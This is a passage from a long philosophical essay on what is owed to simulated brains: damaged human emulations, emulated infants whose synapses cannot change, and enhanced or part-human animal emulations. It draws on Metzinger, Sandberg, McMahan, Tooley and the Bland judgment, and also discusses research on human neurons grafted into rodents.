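| Errors in tracing the wiring | The original images, which someone can trace again |
| Unmeasured synapse strengths | The wiring, and estimates that may improve with neuroscience |
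| Badly chosen settings | The wiring, for which someone has to find better settings |
| Experimental edits | A copy saved before the edit, if there is one |

### Metzinger's comparison with impaired infants

io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes an objection to building conscious machines that the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made in 2003. He imagines researchers asking for money to engineer human infants with intellectual disabilities in order to study how such children develop. He expects any ethics committee in a democracy to refuse. He argues that the first conscious machines could be like those infants. They would have all kinds of deficits, would experience those deficits, and would have "no political lobby" to represent them on any committee.

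The comparison fits Shulman's altered workers well, because the company expects most of them to be impaired and makes them anyway. It fits less well when a laboratory is trying to emulate a healthy adult, because the laboratory hopes to avoid impairment. A closer parallel would be a fertility treatment whose developers expected many impaired children before the first healthy one. An ethics committee should refuse that too, but because of the risk to the children rather than any intent to harm them.

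Metzinger's comparison also makes impairment itself look like the harm. Many people with intellectual disabilities have good lives, and someone who has never had an ability may not miss it. Case B may be worse off in this respect than Metzinger's infants, because it might remember enough of the donor's life to notice what it has lost. Metzinger (2021) argues in *Artificial Suffering* that a being can suffer only if it has a conscious model of itself, through which it experiences pain as its own. On this account, damage that destroyed Case B's self-model would end its suffering, but a self-model that was breaking down could cause suffering.

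The point about the lobby is the most convincing. Infants usually have parents, and disabled people have organisations that campaign for them. But Case B's donor is dead, its makers own the computer, and it can't describe its own condition. Metzinger proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects his argument as resting on a category error. Whoever is right, a ban could prevent beings like Case B but wouldn't help one that already existed. An independent advocate would help it more, and courts already appoint them for patients who can't speak for themselves.

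### Patients without a cure

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The same reasoning has an awkward consequence for human emulations, which Sandberg describes in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* If it is wrong to switch off a biological human in a certain condition, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in that condition. Laboratories could then accumulate many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources, contribute nothing to improving the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

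If a laboratory starts 100 trial emulations a month and 80 of them are incurably damaged, it will have 9,600 patients after ten years. Each may need as much computing power as a healthy emulation. The laboratory would be tempted to decide that they feel nothing. It could also stop making trial emulations, and someone who takes the analogy with human patients seriously may think it should.

Koene raises a related worry about discarding imperfect emulations during model selection. To find good settings, engineers run many versions of a model, compare their behaviour with what they know about the original, keep the best and discard the others. The number of possible versions grows very quickly. With ten unknown settings and five plausible values for each, there are

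5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. No one would try them all, but even an efficient search might run thousands of versions of the same person, some of them confused or in pain. Inverse quotes Sandberg's remark that "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses".

Discarding a model does not always kill something, though. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg once turned off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He wondered whether he had killed something, then decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he stepped on. Engineers could do much of their search for the right settings on models unlikely to feel anything, such as patches of cortex like Case A, and try only the most promising settings on a whole brain, in very short runs.

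If an emulation's makers record the settings, the inputs and any random numbers the program used, they can discard a short run and still reproduce it exactly later. The record takes very little storage because all the versions share one scan. This precaution is less useful for a version that has run for months and formed memories and attachments. That version has become a patient, and its makers need a way to decide what to do with it.

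### Patients who cannot answer

Medicine is the closest guide, because doctors have long had to decide what to do for people with severe brain damage who can't say what they want. They have also learned how easily they can underestimate such patients. In a 2024 study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien and colleagues gave brain-injured adults at six centres spoken instructions, such as to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for matching brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. Of 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60, or 25 per cent, showed matching brain activity.

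The test also missed most of the patients who could visibly follow commands. Only 43 of 112 (38 per cent) passed, so an unresponsive patient who fails may still understand. The patients were not a random sample, so the 25 per cent figure may not hold for all unresponsive patients, but it is high enough to make unresponsiveness poor evidence that a patient lacks awareness.

Case B's makers could try the same test more thoroughly, since they can record every model neuron. They might ask it to imagine moving its right hand and check whether activity rises in the part of the motor cortex that controls that hand. If it reliably does, they could use one imagined movement for "yes" and another for "no", and Case B could answer some questions about its own treatment. A failed test would prove little, because Case B's language is broken and it might not understand the request. A pass would show that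 Case B can follow an instruction, but it would mean less than it does in a patient, because it wouldn't persuade someone who doubts that software can feel anything.

### The reasoning in *Bland*

Anthony Bland was 17 when he was caught in the crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989. Lack of oxygen destroyed his cortex but left his brainstem working. He could breathe unaided and open his eyes, but doctors found no sign of awareness. He had never said what he would want in such a condition. After more than three years, his hospital, with his parents' support, asked the courts whether it could lawfully stop tube-feeding him. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, agreed that it could in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993).

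Lord Goff began with the sanctity of life, which he called fundamental but not absolute. A doctor who gives a lethal injection commits murder, even out of mercy. Stopping life support is an omission, which is unlawful only if the doctor has a duty to continue. Bland couldn't consent, so doctors could treat him only if treatment served his interests. The right question was therefore whether continuing treatment was in his interests, not whether dying was. He was unconscious with no prospect of improvement, so treatment could do nothing for him, and the duty to provide it had ended. Lord Mustill said more bluntly that Bland had "no best interests of any kind".

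This doesn't give Case B's makers permission to switch it off. Case B is in distress, so it has interests, and Lord Mustill warned that even "glimmerings of awareness" would make the decision far more difficult. For patients who are aware, Lord Goff described a separate approach, which weighs the burdens of treatment against its benefits. He cited an earlier case in which the test was whether life would be intolerable to the child, though he left the exact principles open. Case B's makers would have trouble showing that its life was intolerable if they hadn't tried silencing the circuits that cause its distress.

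The distinction between killing and letting die is harder to apply to software. Every emulation, even a healthy one, depends on a computer that someone has to power. If cutting the power were only an omission, a company could let a healthy emulation die by not paying the electricity bill. But in the House of Lords' decision in *Airedale NHS Trust v. Bland* (1993), Lord Goff thought that an intruder who switched off a patient's ventilator would be actively interfering, even if a doctor could lawfully do the same. The difference depends on the duty of the person at the switch. Lord Keith added that someone who takes on the care of a helpless person can't lawfully give it up unless somebody else takes over. Case B's makers took on that responsibility when they started the emulation. Unlike Bland's doctors, they may also have caused the injury.

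The judges could rely on safeguards that the British Medical Association's ethics committee had recommended. Doctors were to attempt rehabilitation for at least six months, wait a year before confirming the diagnosis, obtain the agreement of two other independent doctors and give great weight to the family's wishes. Independent examiners would be just as useful for Case B, but a waiting period would not. The Fudan simulation reached 1/120th of natural speed, and at that speed an emulation would experience a year as about three days. If its synapses couldn't change, it might never recover however long anyone waited. A better safeguard would be to require a certain number of serious attempts at repair.

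Courts in the United States often ask what the patient would have chosen. Lord Mustill dismissed this test as a fiction in Bland's case, but for Case B there could be unusually good evidence. If a later attempt with the same scan produces a healthy emulation, someone can ask that emulation what it would want for Case B. It would know the donor's values better than any relative. But it would never have been in Case B's condition, and it might be competing with Case B for computing time, so its answer shouldn't be decisive.

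English law has since become less strict about requiring court approval. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports on the case of Mr Y, a man in a vegetative state whose family and doctors agreed that his feeding should stop. The UK Supreme Court did not require court approval in every such case, reasoning that the basic question is whether giving the treatment is lawful, which depends on the patient's best interests. This rule is reasonable for hospitals, which have no claim to own their patients. A company that owns the only copy of Case B has more to gain from a convenient decision, so it should need outside approval even when everyone involved agrees.

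### Pausing, restoring and repairing

Bland's doctors could only keep feeding him or let him die. Case B's makers have other choices, including pausing it, which would cause no pain but would not repair the damage. A pause may still harm Case B by taking away time that was worth having. If the donor's widow visits every evening, Case B would lose those visits during a ten-year pause, and she may be dead when it restarts. Its makers should therefore try to relieve its distress first and pause it only if that fails.

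Pausing greatly weakens the case for deletion, because it ends Case B's suffering just as quickly. Keeping a paused emulation also takes far fewer computing resources than running it. If memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the earlier estimate for a mouse implies that a simple human emulation needs roughly 1,200 to 2,500 terabytes, but an archived copy needs no processors. A pause leaves time to develop better methods, whereas Bland's doctors agreed that he would never improve. Even if the scan has permanently lost some of the donor's memories, future engineers may be able to stop Case B's distress.

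Some reasons for deletion remain. The donor may have clearly refused to let anyone keep a copy in this condition, and Lord Goff accepted that a patient's earlier refusal of treatment can still bind doctors after the patient loses the ability to decide. Deletion would also prevent anyone from stealing a stored copy and running it cruelly. A paused emulation shows no distress and costs little to store, so a laboratory could easily forget it. Sandberg asked whether such emulations should be stored indefinitely. If nobody intends to restart Case B, storing it has much the same result for it as deleting it, so each pause should have a set date for independent review.

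Restoring an earlier state can help if Case B once worked properly and a bad edit damaged it. If the damage was there from the start, there is no healthy state to restore. Shulman notes that, on views that emphasise psychological similarity, replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before may be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. That seems plausible for one lost night. But if Case B has lived with its damage for a year, restoring it would erase a year of experiences and perhaps a friendship.

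It is also doubtful whether restoration cures Case B. If the engineers start the earlier copy on another computer and leave Case B running, there is now a healthy emulation, but Case B is as distressed as before. Deleting Case B afterwards would not make it well. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Just over a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Restoration is a harder case, as Shulman's discussion implies, because the teletransporter copies the person's current state. The restored emulation and Case B are more like siblings that branched from the same earlier state.

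Repair from the original scan can be a cure, depending on how the engineers do it. If they correct a misrouted bundle of fibres in Case B and leave its memories of the past year alone, the repair resembles surgery, and Case B is still there to benefit. But if they build a new emulation from the same scan and delete Case B, they have replaced it, even if the new emulation has all the abilities they hoped to restore. Replacement may be good for the donor's family, but it doesn't help Case B.

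Many real repairs would fall between these extremes. If a section of the donor's brain is missing, engineers might fill the gap with typical wiring from other people, which could restore Case B's language but also give it habits the donor never had. A partly successful repair might leave Case B just able to understand what had happened to it, and frightened by it. Testing the repair on a copy first could reduce that risk, but the copy would be as distressed as Case B and would need the same protection. Engineers should therefore test as much of the repair as they can on isolated regions, and make a full copy only when the repair has a good chance of helping.

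### Human rights despite impairment

The argument for giving Case B full human rights starts from how the law treats patients. Bland had no awareness, yet a doctor who gave him a lethal injection would have committed murder. Lord Mustill rejected the idea that incapacity makes one life intrinsically worth less than another, calling it "the first step on a very dangerous road". If a patient with no awareness keeps these rights, it seems odd that Case B should lose them because of damage that left it aware. The 2024 study adds a practical reason. Doctors can miss awareness in patients they are trying to help, and a laboratory assessing Case B might benefit from missing it. If rights shrank with measured capacities, every such mistake would reduce the emulation's protection, and a company could impair an emulation on purpose to escape its duties.

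Someone who bases status only on present capacities will reject this comparison and put Case B on the same step as a mouse. They can still accept most of the precautions above, because the reasons for pausing Case B and silencing its pain don't depend on its being human.

Another objection is that Case B can have full status without the same rights always requiring the same treatment. A healthy emulation would usually want to keep running, but it would be cruel to keep Case B running in constant terror. Lord Goff quoted a Massachusetts court's view that always imposing on incompetent patients what many rational people would refuse would "downgrade" their status. Equal status therefore requires some way of refusing on their behalf. An independent guardian would exercise Case B's right to refuse treatment, following the donor's instructions where they clearly applied. Under the right to life,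 Case B could not be deleted for other people's benefit, but it could be paused when nothing else relieved its suffering. The right not to be an experimental subject would rule out research that did not benefit Case B, unless the risk to it was very low.

This is the better position, because severe loss changes what is good for Case B without giving anyone else a stronger claim to use it. It could be abused, since a laboratory might claim that Case B's rights now require whatever decision is convenient. One test is whether the laboratory would make the same decision if computing power were free and it had no research to gain. If not, it is putting its own interests first.

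Computing power will cost money, and full rights don't entitle a patient to unlimited resources. Lord Mustill thought that weighing Bland's care against the needs of other patients was a job for Parliament, not the courts, and the same could apply to the 9,600 emulations in Sandberg's problem. But a legislature could ration their running time instead of choosing which to delete. With 100 computers, each running one emulation at natural speed, every patient could have nearly four days a year. For those whose lives were worth living, each period would seem to follow directly from the last, although their visitors would be a year older each time.

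## What is owed to an emulation of an infant?

A guardian for Case B can look for what the donor would have wanted, because the donor had a life before the scan. Cases C and D are copies of newborn babies, who have not yet formed any values that could guide a guardian.

Someone might still have reasons to scan a baby. A newborn's brain already contains most of its neurons but has about a third of the volume of an adult's, so technicians would have less tissue to slice and photograph. Parents of a dying baby might hope to keep the child in some form. A company might want a mind that it could raise in software from the start, without an adult's memories. Scanning destroys the brain, so all of these plans require a baby who has died or soon will.

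Sandberg's *Being Nice to Software Animals and Babies* (2014) discusses animal and infant emulations together, along with volunteers, distressed versions, self-ownership and the moral status of software. BioEdge reports that he generally advises assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original. Applying this advice to Cases C and D requires finding out what a newborn can experience.

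### When infants become conscious

In the 1980s, surgeons still operated on babies without anaesthesia fairly often. Around 2000, newborns in intensive care still routinely went through procedures such as intubation without pain relief, according to *Markers of consciousness in infants* (Frohlich and Bayne, 2024).

Researchers disagree about when experience begins. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) describe two views in *Consciousness in the cradle*. On the late-onset view, consciousness needs cognitive capacities that infants lack until their first birthday at the earliest. On the early-onset view, it is probably present at or soon after birth and may arise in the last three months of pregnancy. One of them wrote in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness* that they had concluded infants have some form of experience by birth, and perhaps in late pregnancy.

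Babies can't report what they experience, and no single test that works in adults is certain to work in them. The team therefore looks for a cluster, meaning several markers of consciousness that appear at about the same age. Taylor and Bremner, in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, welcome the method but think it faces some complications. Frohlich and Bayne list these markers, among others:

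| Marker | Youngest age at which it appears |
|---|---|
| The default-mode network and an attention network influence each other as in adults | Birth |
| The brain reacts to a break in a longer pattern of sounds | Birth, and perhaps the last weeks of pregnancy |
| The infant directs its own attention | About 4 months |
| One stimulus briefly blocks awareness of the next | 5 months |
| Sight changes what the infant hears | 5 months, less reliably at 4 |

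In the test with sounds, researchers might play three low tones and a high one many times, then play four low tones. The last tone matches the others in its group, so a surprise response in the brain must mean that it has picked up the pattern across groups. Adults generally show this response only when they are conscious. The last marker is the McGurk effect, in which someone who hears "ba" while watching lips form "ga" perceives "da". In adults, the effect disappears if the experimenter keeps them from consciously seeing the lips.

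Frohlich and Bayne conclude that consciousness is likely by five months, if not earlier. They think the brain networks make it plausible that newborns have at least brief periods of consciousness, although the behavioural markers are not yet present at birth. The evidence for consciousness at the age where Cases C and D start is therefore suggestive but incomplete. Case D could show the later markers after running for a few months, but Case C never could because it stays a newborn. Case C might even fail the test with sounds if picking up the pattern requires synapses to change, so its failures would be poor evidence that it feels nothing.

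None of the markers detects pain. Frohlich and Bayne say there is no well-confirmed way to tell whether a young infant feels pain or merely has nerves that register damage. Doctors give infants anaesthetics anyway, and have to weigh the possible pain against the harm the drugs can do. A modeller who can silence the pain circuits in Case C has less potential harm to weigh against the pain, and so has less excuse for leaving the circuits on.

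When spinal anaesthesia blocks signals from a young infant's body, the infant falls into a sleep-like state with slow brain waves. An infant emulation might do the same if it received no sensory signals, so as a precaution its makers could check the wiring in that state before connecting a body.

### Potential to become a person

Accounts that base moral status on present capacities have trouble giving a newborn a higher status than a dog. The oldest solution is to count potential as well. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a being has full moral status if it has sophisticated cognitive capacities or can develop them without losing its identity.

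The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Similarly, a child doesn't have an adult's property rights just because it will be an adult one day. In general, having the potential to meet a condition doesn't give anyone the rights that come with meeting it.

Defenders of the view can reply that potential creates claims short of full status. Children can't vote, but adults would wrong them by failing to prepare them to vote later. Adults act as trustees for the people the children will become, and perhaps they must not destroy that potential either. Feinberg's example does not refute this more modest claim.

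Case D has this kind of potential and Case C, as it stands, does not, but the difference between them might be one line in a settings file. If the program already contains working rules for how synapses change and someone has switched them off, it is natural to say that Case C had the potential to develop all along. Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, similarly point out that nobody describes children born with cataracts as never having had the potential to see. But if no one has written the rules, Case C needs something added from outside. As with modal personism, counting such outside help would mean that many animals have this potential too, including the kitten in Michael Tooley's example, which an injection could turn into a person.

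Developers can also remove an emulation's potential by planning to delete it. Some philosophers deny that a foetus has the relevant potential if it will in fact die as a foetus, whatever the cause. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that has scheduled Case D's deletion for Friday could say that Case D has no potential to lose. The trustee version avoids this result, because a trustee who has decided to empty the account still has a trustee's duties.

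### How much a newborn loses by dying

McMahan approaches infants through their interests. In McMahan's *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and on how closely they are connected to the self who will receive it. The connections include memories, lasting desires and beliefs, traits of character, and the continued capacity for consciousness. McMahan gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

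interest in living = *Y* · *r*

where *Y* is the number of good years ahead and *r* is the average strength of the connection, from 0 to 1. With invented values for *r*, the results look like this:

| Who would die | Good years lost (*Y*) | Connection (*r*) | Interest in living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case D on its first day | 80 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Case D after five years | 75 | 0.2 | 15 |
| A sound emulation of a 20-year-old | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |

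On McMahan's account, death becomes a greater misfortune as the mind develops, even though fewer years remain. If only the lost years counted, the worst time to die would be the first moment of existence. He finds this implausible because it would make the death of a foetus a much greater misfortune than the death of a child.

The low figure for a newborn troubles many people. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) notes that a newborn is slightly connected to its adult self, so an early death harms it at least slightly. *Time-Relative Interests and Abortion* (2007) raises the worry that if the account permits abortion, it also permits infanticide. McMahan accepts that death is generally worse for a young adult than for a newborn, and he defends this against Tim Campbell's objections in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*. The low figure also creates an awkward incentive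 in a laboratory. If deleting Case D on its first day does about a tenth of the harm of deleting it at five, a company with doubts about the project has a reason to delete it early.

Case C is harder to score. It might run for centuries, but only as a newborn, so each year would contain less of value than a year of an ordinary life. It will never remember anything, but its few traits will never change, so in that respect it stays closer to its future self than Case D does. Perhaps its interest in continuing remains small, while Case D's grows each month.

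A newborn's interest in avoiding immediate pain hardly weakens, because the newborn who would feel the pain is the one who exists now. McMahan also thinks these connections matter less where suffering is at stake than where benefits are. Cases C and D therefore both have a strong claim to pain relief, whatever the table implies about their deaths.

McMahan counts two mental states as connected only if they belong to the same functioning brain tissue, and he thinks he would have no self-interested reason to care about the future of a perfect replica of himself. If he is right, the parents of a dying baby cannot save it by having it scanned, and Case D is a different child who starts with the same wiring. Someone who thinks similarity is enough will disagree, though a newborn has few memories for a copy to preserve.

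### Being raised as a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) argue that a baby can already take part in a "person-rearing relationship", while a dog with similar abilities cannot. They compare the baby to a beginner at the piano who slowly presses the right keys and who, in their view, is playing incompletely rather than badly. They think a baby who smiles back when a parent smiles is likewise following a rule incompletely, as a first step in practical reasoning.

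The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions. It must be reasonable for the carer to aim for the baby to become a cognitively sophisticated person, and the baby's activities must be a feasible means to that aim. The baby's status rests on its capacity to take part, so an abandoned baby keeps that status, just as a person can still be able to play squash without an opponent. The account gives the baby a higher status than the dog's but does not guarantee full status.

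Case D seems to meet both conditions if it has a face, a carer and enough speed. At the 1/120th of natural speed that the Fudan simulation reached, five seconds of smiling would take ten minutes, and an 18-year childhood would take 2,160 years. No one could reasonably aim to raise a child at that rate. Defenders of the account could treat the slow computer as an obstacle outside Case D, like the missing squash opponent. If they didn't, they would have to accept that buying faster processors would raise Case D's moral status.

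Babies usually start smiling at people at about six weeks old, so Case C will never reach even this game. Tannenbaum and Jaworska include many humans who will never become persons, on the grounds that a carer can keep becoming a person as the standard and aim for the next best thing. But even the next best thing requires some learning, and Case C can't learn from anything it does. Unless its carers can also have its synapses switched on, the account gives it no more than it gives a dog.

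Timmerman and Fischer argue that the account goes wrong once its supporters define flourishing. Against defining it by the norm for a being's species, they describe Anomaly, a girl with human parents whose mutation makes her the only member of a new species. She looks human, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. On this definition, becoming a person is not part of flourishing for her species, so she has a lower status than a human child with the same abilities and prospects, which they find unacceptable. An emulation has no clear species, so Case D could be in Anomaly's position.

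The alternative is to judge flourishing by the highest capacities the individual has had, or had the potential to have. Timmerman and Fischer imagine a puppy, Briefly, whose genes a scientist edits so that it could grow into a person. She soon reverses the edit, and they doubt that the puppy's status is any different afterwards. Case C could easily go through a similar change if an engineer enabled synaptic change for an hour and then disabled it. On this version of the account, that hour could raise Case C's status permanently, so a company that wanted to avoid obligations would make sure that nobody ever enabled synaptic change, even as a test.

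### Is it wrong to disable development?

A laboratory might deliberately keep an emulated newborn's synapses from changing, so that it never learns and can begin every experiment in the same condition. A company might sell such an emulation to people who want a baby that never grows up.

What would be wrong with stopping the newborn's development is hard to explain in terms of its own interests. McMahan faces a similar difficulty with injuries before birth. A foetus has only weak interests in its later life, so he used to say that an injury is wrong because it frustrates the strong interests the person will have later. That explanation doesn't cover Case C, which will never have those interests. If an engineer halved Case D's ability to learn, there might later be an adult who could complain, but if development stops completely, there will be no such adult.

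McMahan also now doubts the explanation in many of the cases it was meant for. He describes a girl whose mother could have prevented her spina bifida, a condition of the spine. As an adult, she has a partner, friends and ambitions she would not otherwise have had, and she may have no good reason to wish for a life without the condition. He still thinks the mother acted wrongly. He compares her to a woman who gains a minor benefit by implanting an embryo that will have a lifetime well-being of 1,000 instead of one that would have had 1,300. The choice of embryo leaves nobody worse off than they would have been, yet it seems wrong, and he concludes that such choices must be more serious than common-sense morality has recognised.

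This comparison fits the choice between Cases C and D well. If working rules for synaptic change exist, a developer who decides before the first run to leave them off chooses a life with very little in it when the same scan could have produced a full one. This is wrong even if Case C has no strong interest in growing up. If nobody knows the rules, Case D isn't an option, and the developer has to decide whether to start a newborn that cannot grow. Curiosity doesn't seem a good enough reason to do so.

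Freezing the synapses after Case D has run for three years would be much worse, like leaving a toddler permanently unable to form new memories. The child would keep its attachments and half-learned words but could never add to them. On McMahan's account, it already has substantial interests, which the change would frustrate.

Case C has an infant's claim to comfort and freedom from pain, most of which a good welfare code would also provide. Its present capacities give it no stronger right to go on living than Case E has, since even a mouse can learn. Unlike an ordinary mouse, it also has a claim to the repair of a defect that its makers caused or chose. This claim is strongest if the rules already work in Case D, because repair then takes little work and makes a whole life possible. If the rules don't exist yet, Case C's makers should pause it until they do.

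### Consent, guardians and growing up

Parents can usually consent to treatment that is in their baby's interests and, after a death, to an autopsy or organ donation. A scan that leads to a running emulation fits neither category well. If the emulation would be the same child, the scan resembles an experimental treatment, and the parents should ask whether the child would benefit. With early emulations the child probably would not, because most would be damaged. If the emulation would be someone new, agreeing to the scan is more like deciding to have another baby, and it does not entitle the parents to sign away the new child's interests. On either view, they may be able to permit the scan, but not to hand over the emulation for research.

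Nobody should run an emulation of an infant until emulations of consenting adults work reliably, because adults can accept the risk for themselves. Old tissue needs particular care, since parents who gave a baby's brain to a research collection decades ago did not agree to a copy that might wake up. For new scans, the team that wants the tissue should have no part in the baby's treatment, as hospitals already require for transplants.

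The parents are the obvious guardians for Case D, but grief could distort their judgement. Parents who can't bear to lose their baby might prefer Case C, because it will always be the baby they remember. The company that owns the computer has a worse conflict of interest. The law already gives newborns rights without testing their abilities, so Case D would not have to demonstrate any particular ability to have an independent guardian.

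Above all, the guardian would need authority over edits to Case D. *Our Moral Duties to Artificial Intelligences* (2015) argues that people who have shaped an AI's desires should take a more active interest in whether those desires are good for it than they would with another human being. But adjusting the desires against its wishes may cancel its autonomy. Case D has few wishes at first, so an engineer could make it placid before it could object, and the guardian would have to object on its behalf. *Sims and Vulnerability* regards protecting vulnerable emulations as mainly a matter of designing institutions, and favours several competing ones over a central monopoly. Competition would let a guardian move Case D away from a bad host. It could also let a company shop for the most lenient guardian, so the company shouldn't choose the guardian.

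No one has a duty to start an infant emulation, but starting one with changeable synapses seems to create a duty to let it grow up, for the same reason that trustees must prepare children for adult life. Its makers should therefore secure the computing power, body and carers for a whole childhood before the first run. Carers are likely to be the scarcest of these, because a laboratory can make a thousand copies of Case D in an afternoon, and each copy would need its own family.

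If the money runs out, pausing the emulation early does less harm than pausing it late. A newborn has barely formed any attachments, whereas a four-year-old would wake to find its parents older or gone. Pausing also means the makers need not decide whether deleting a newborn does it little harm, as on McMahan's account, or is a grave wrong, as on the potential view. As Case D learns to make its own decisions, its guardian's powers should shrink. When it is grown, it should have a say in what happens to the original scan, because anyone with access could use it to start the same newborn again.

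## What is owed to an enhanced or part-human animal emulation?

Case F, the pig emulation with some language and an enlarged frontal cortex, started as a copy of an ordinary pig. It may become a person because engineers altered it, whereas Case D, the infant emulation that can learn, would become one by growing up. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg recommends erring on the side of caution with emulated laboratory animals, because nobody can know whether they are conscious. On that advice, even an unaltered copy of the pig should have a welfare code. Case F needs more protection than that only if the alterations gave it a claim that the original pig lacked.

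### Three routes to a talking pig

Engineers could enlarge the pig's circuits by adding neurons that follow the pattern of its cortex. They could train or edit the network until it could use language and make plans. They could also scan a piece of cortex from a human donor and join the emulated piece to the pig's emulated brain. Suppose three laboratories each use a different method, and all three pigs say they don't want to take part in tomorrow's experiment.

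If the three minds are the same, the pigs differ only in their histories, so by Schwitzgebel and Garza's Difference Test they have the same moral status. But how each mind came about affects how sure anyone can be that the minds are the same.

Enlarging the pig's cortex might bring no new ability, but any it did bring would have to come from the pig's own kind of circuitry. The results of training are easier to misread, because an added language component could produce fluent refusals whatever the pig felt, just as a trained link let a worm's wiring make a fly's body walk. The laboratory could check for this by silencing the pig's pain circuits and leaving the language component alone. If the pig still complains of the same pain, its words are poor evidence about its feelings.

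Circuits from an adult donor might carry the donor's vocabulary or fear of flying. If the emulation refused something, nobody could tell at first whether the refusal expressed the animal's wish or the donor's. The laboratory also needs the donor's consent for this particular use, because someone who agrees to a brain scan has not agreed to have part of it built into an emulated pig.

### Tooley's kitten

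Any pig emulation could become a person once the tools to alter it exist. Michael Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), tests whether the potential to become a person gives rights to an animal. He imagines a chemical, which later writers often call a serum, that makes an injected kitten grow into a cat with the mental abilities of an adult human. Tooley thinks cats that had developed this way would have the same right to life as people, but that it would not be seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten uninjected and kill it instead.

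He next relies on what he calls the moral symmetry principle. Under this principle, choosing not to start a process is morally no different from stopping it before it produces the outcome that matters, if the motives are the same and neither choice takes much effort. If someone injects a kitten by accident, the principle implies that it isn't seriously wrong to stop the change, even by killing the kitten, as long as the kitten has not yet developed the abilities that would give it a right to life.

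Tooley is arguing against the claim that a human foetus has a right to life because it will normally develop into a person. The injected kitten will also develop into a person, so he concludes that if its potential doesn't give it a right to life, the foetus's potential doesn't either. He thinks a being has a serious right to life only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one. A kitten without this concept can still want a pain to stop, and he thinks this gives it a right not to be tortured.

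According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), the philosopher Christopher Kaczor challenges both the lesson Tooley draws from the uninjected kitten and the symmetry principle. The symmetry principle is easier to challenge, because injecting a kitten would give it a new future, whereas stopping the change takes away a future it is already heading towards. Anyone who started the change on purpose may also have taken on a duty to complete it. But these points don't establish a right to life. On McMahan's account of interests, a newborn kitten is so weakly connected to its distant future that losing that future is only a small loss to it.

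The software equivalent of the injection would be a program that turns a pig emulation into a talking one. Once that program exists, engineers could presumably adapt it for Case E and every other animal emulation. If the mere possibility of becoming a person gives an emulation rights, then all of them have rights, including every stored copy of a mouse. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, makes a similar argument about misfortune. If impaired people are badly off because genetic engineering could have given them greater abilities, then so are animals and ordinary people. It is much more plausible that the possibility of enhancement protects no one by itself.

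An edit already under way is a more serious matter. If the program takes thirty days, Tooley's view would let the laboratory cancel it on day ten, but perhaps not on day twenty-five, when the pig may have begun to think of itself as lasting through time. This might happen before the pig can talk, because Tooley accepts that a being can have such a concept without language. He worries that some adult animals already have it and that killing them is therefore murder. The laboratory should decide whether it is willing to look after the enhanced pig before it starts the program.

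### Rodents with human brain cells

Biologists have been putting human cells into animals' brains for more than twenty years. In February 2000 the Stanford biologist Irving Weissman asked the law professor Henry Greely about a plan to make a mouse with working human neurons. *Thinking About the Human Neuron Mouse* (Greely, Cho and colleagues, 2007) discusses the plan. Weissman wanted to use mice whose own neurons die around birth, so that human neurons could replace them. After about six months of work, Greely and four colleagues advised in a report that the experiment could ethically go ahead, with limits and checkpoints. In PBS's *Extended Interview Hank Greely*, Greely said that Weissman had accepted the advice but had not yet done the experiment. Weissman and Rusty Gage did create a mouse with millions of human cells in its brain, but The Day's *Stanford scientists grow human brain cells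 in rats* (2022) reports that the cells never fully integrated and eventually died.

Later transplants worked much better. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, put human brain organoids into the touch-processing cortex of rats three to seven days old, when its connections are still forming. The grafts grew ninefold in three months, and *Animus* puts the human share of the rats' cortex at up to one-sixth. When the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, about 54 per cent of the human neurons they recorded fired more.

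The human cells could also influence what a rat did. The team made the cells sensitive to blue light, then gave the rats water if they licked while blue light, but not red light, shone on the graft. By day 15, 89 per cent of these rats had learned to lick for the blue light. None of the rats whose grafts lacked the light-sensitive protein learned this. The result shows that human neurons can drive an animal's behaviour, but not that the animal has human thoughts, since a rat only had to learn that a certain signal meant water. The researchers found no problems with the rats' movement or memory, but they were testing for damage, not for abilities that rats normally lack. Greely, whom Stanford asked to evaluate the project, thought existing oversight could handle such work. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford scientists grow human brain cells in rats*, he added that the issues would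 need reassessment as the science developed.

A newer Stanford experiment, described in *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026), replaced nearly the whole cortex of mice with human tissue. A genetic change kept the mice from developing about 98 per cent of their cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory, and the researchers filled the space with human organoids a few days after birth. Three months later, the grafts made up 91.9 per cent of the cortical tissue in the seven mice measured. Unlike mice without the grafts, these mice could remember which parts of a Y-shaped maze they had explored. They also spent less time at the centre of a dark chamber than the other mice, which researchers usually read as a sign of anxiety.

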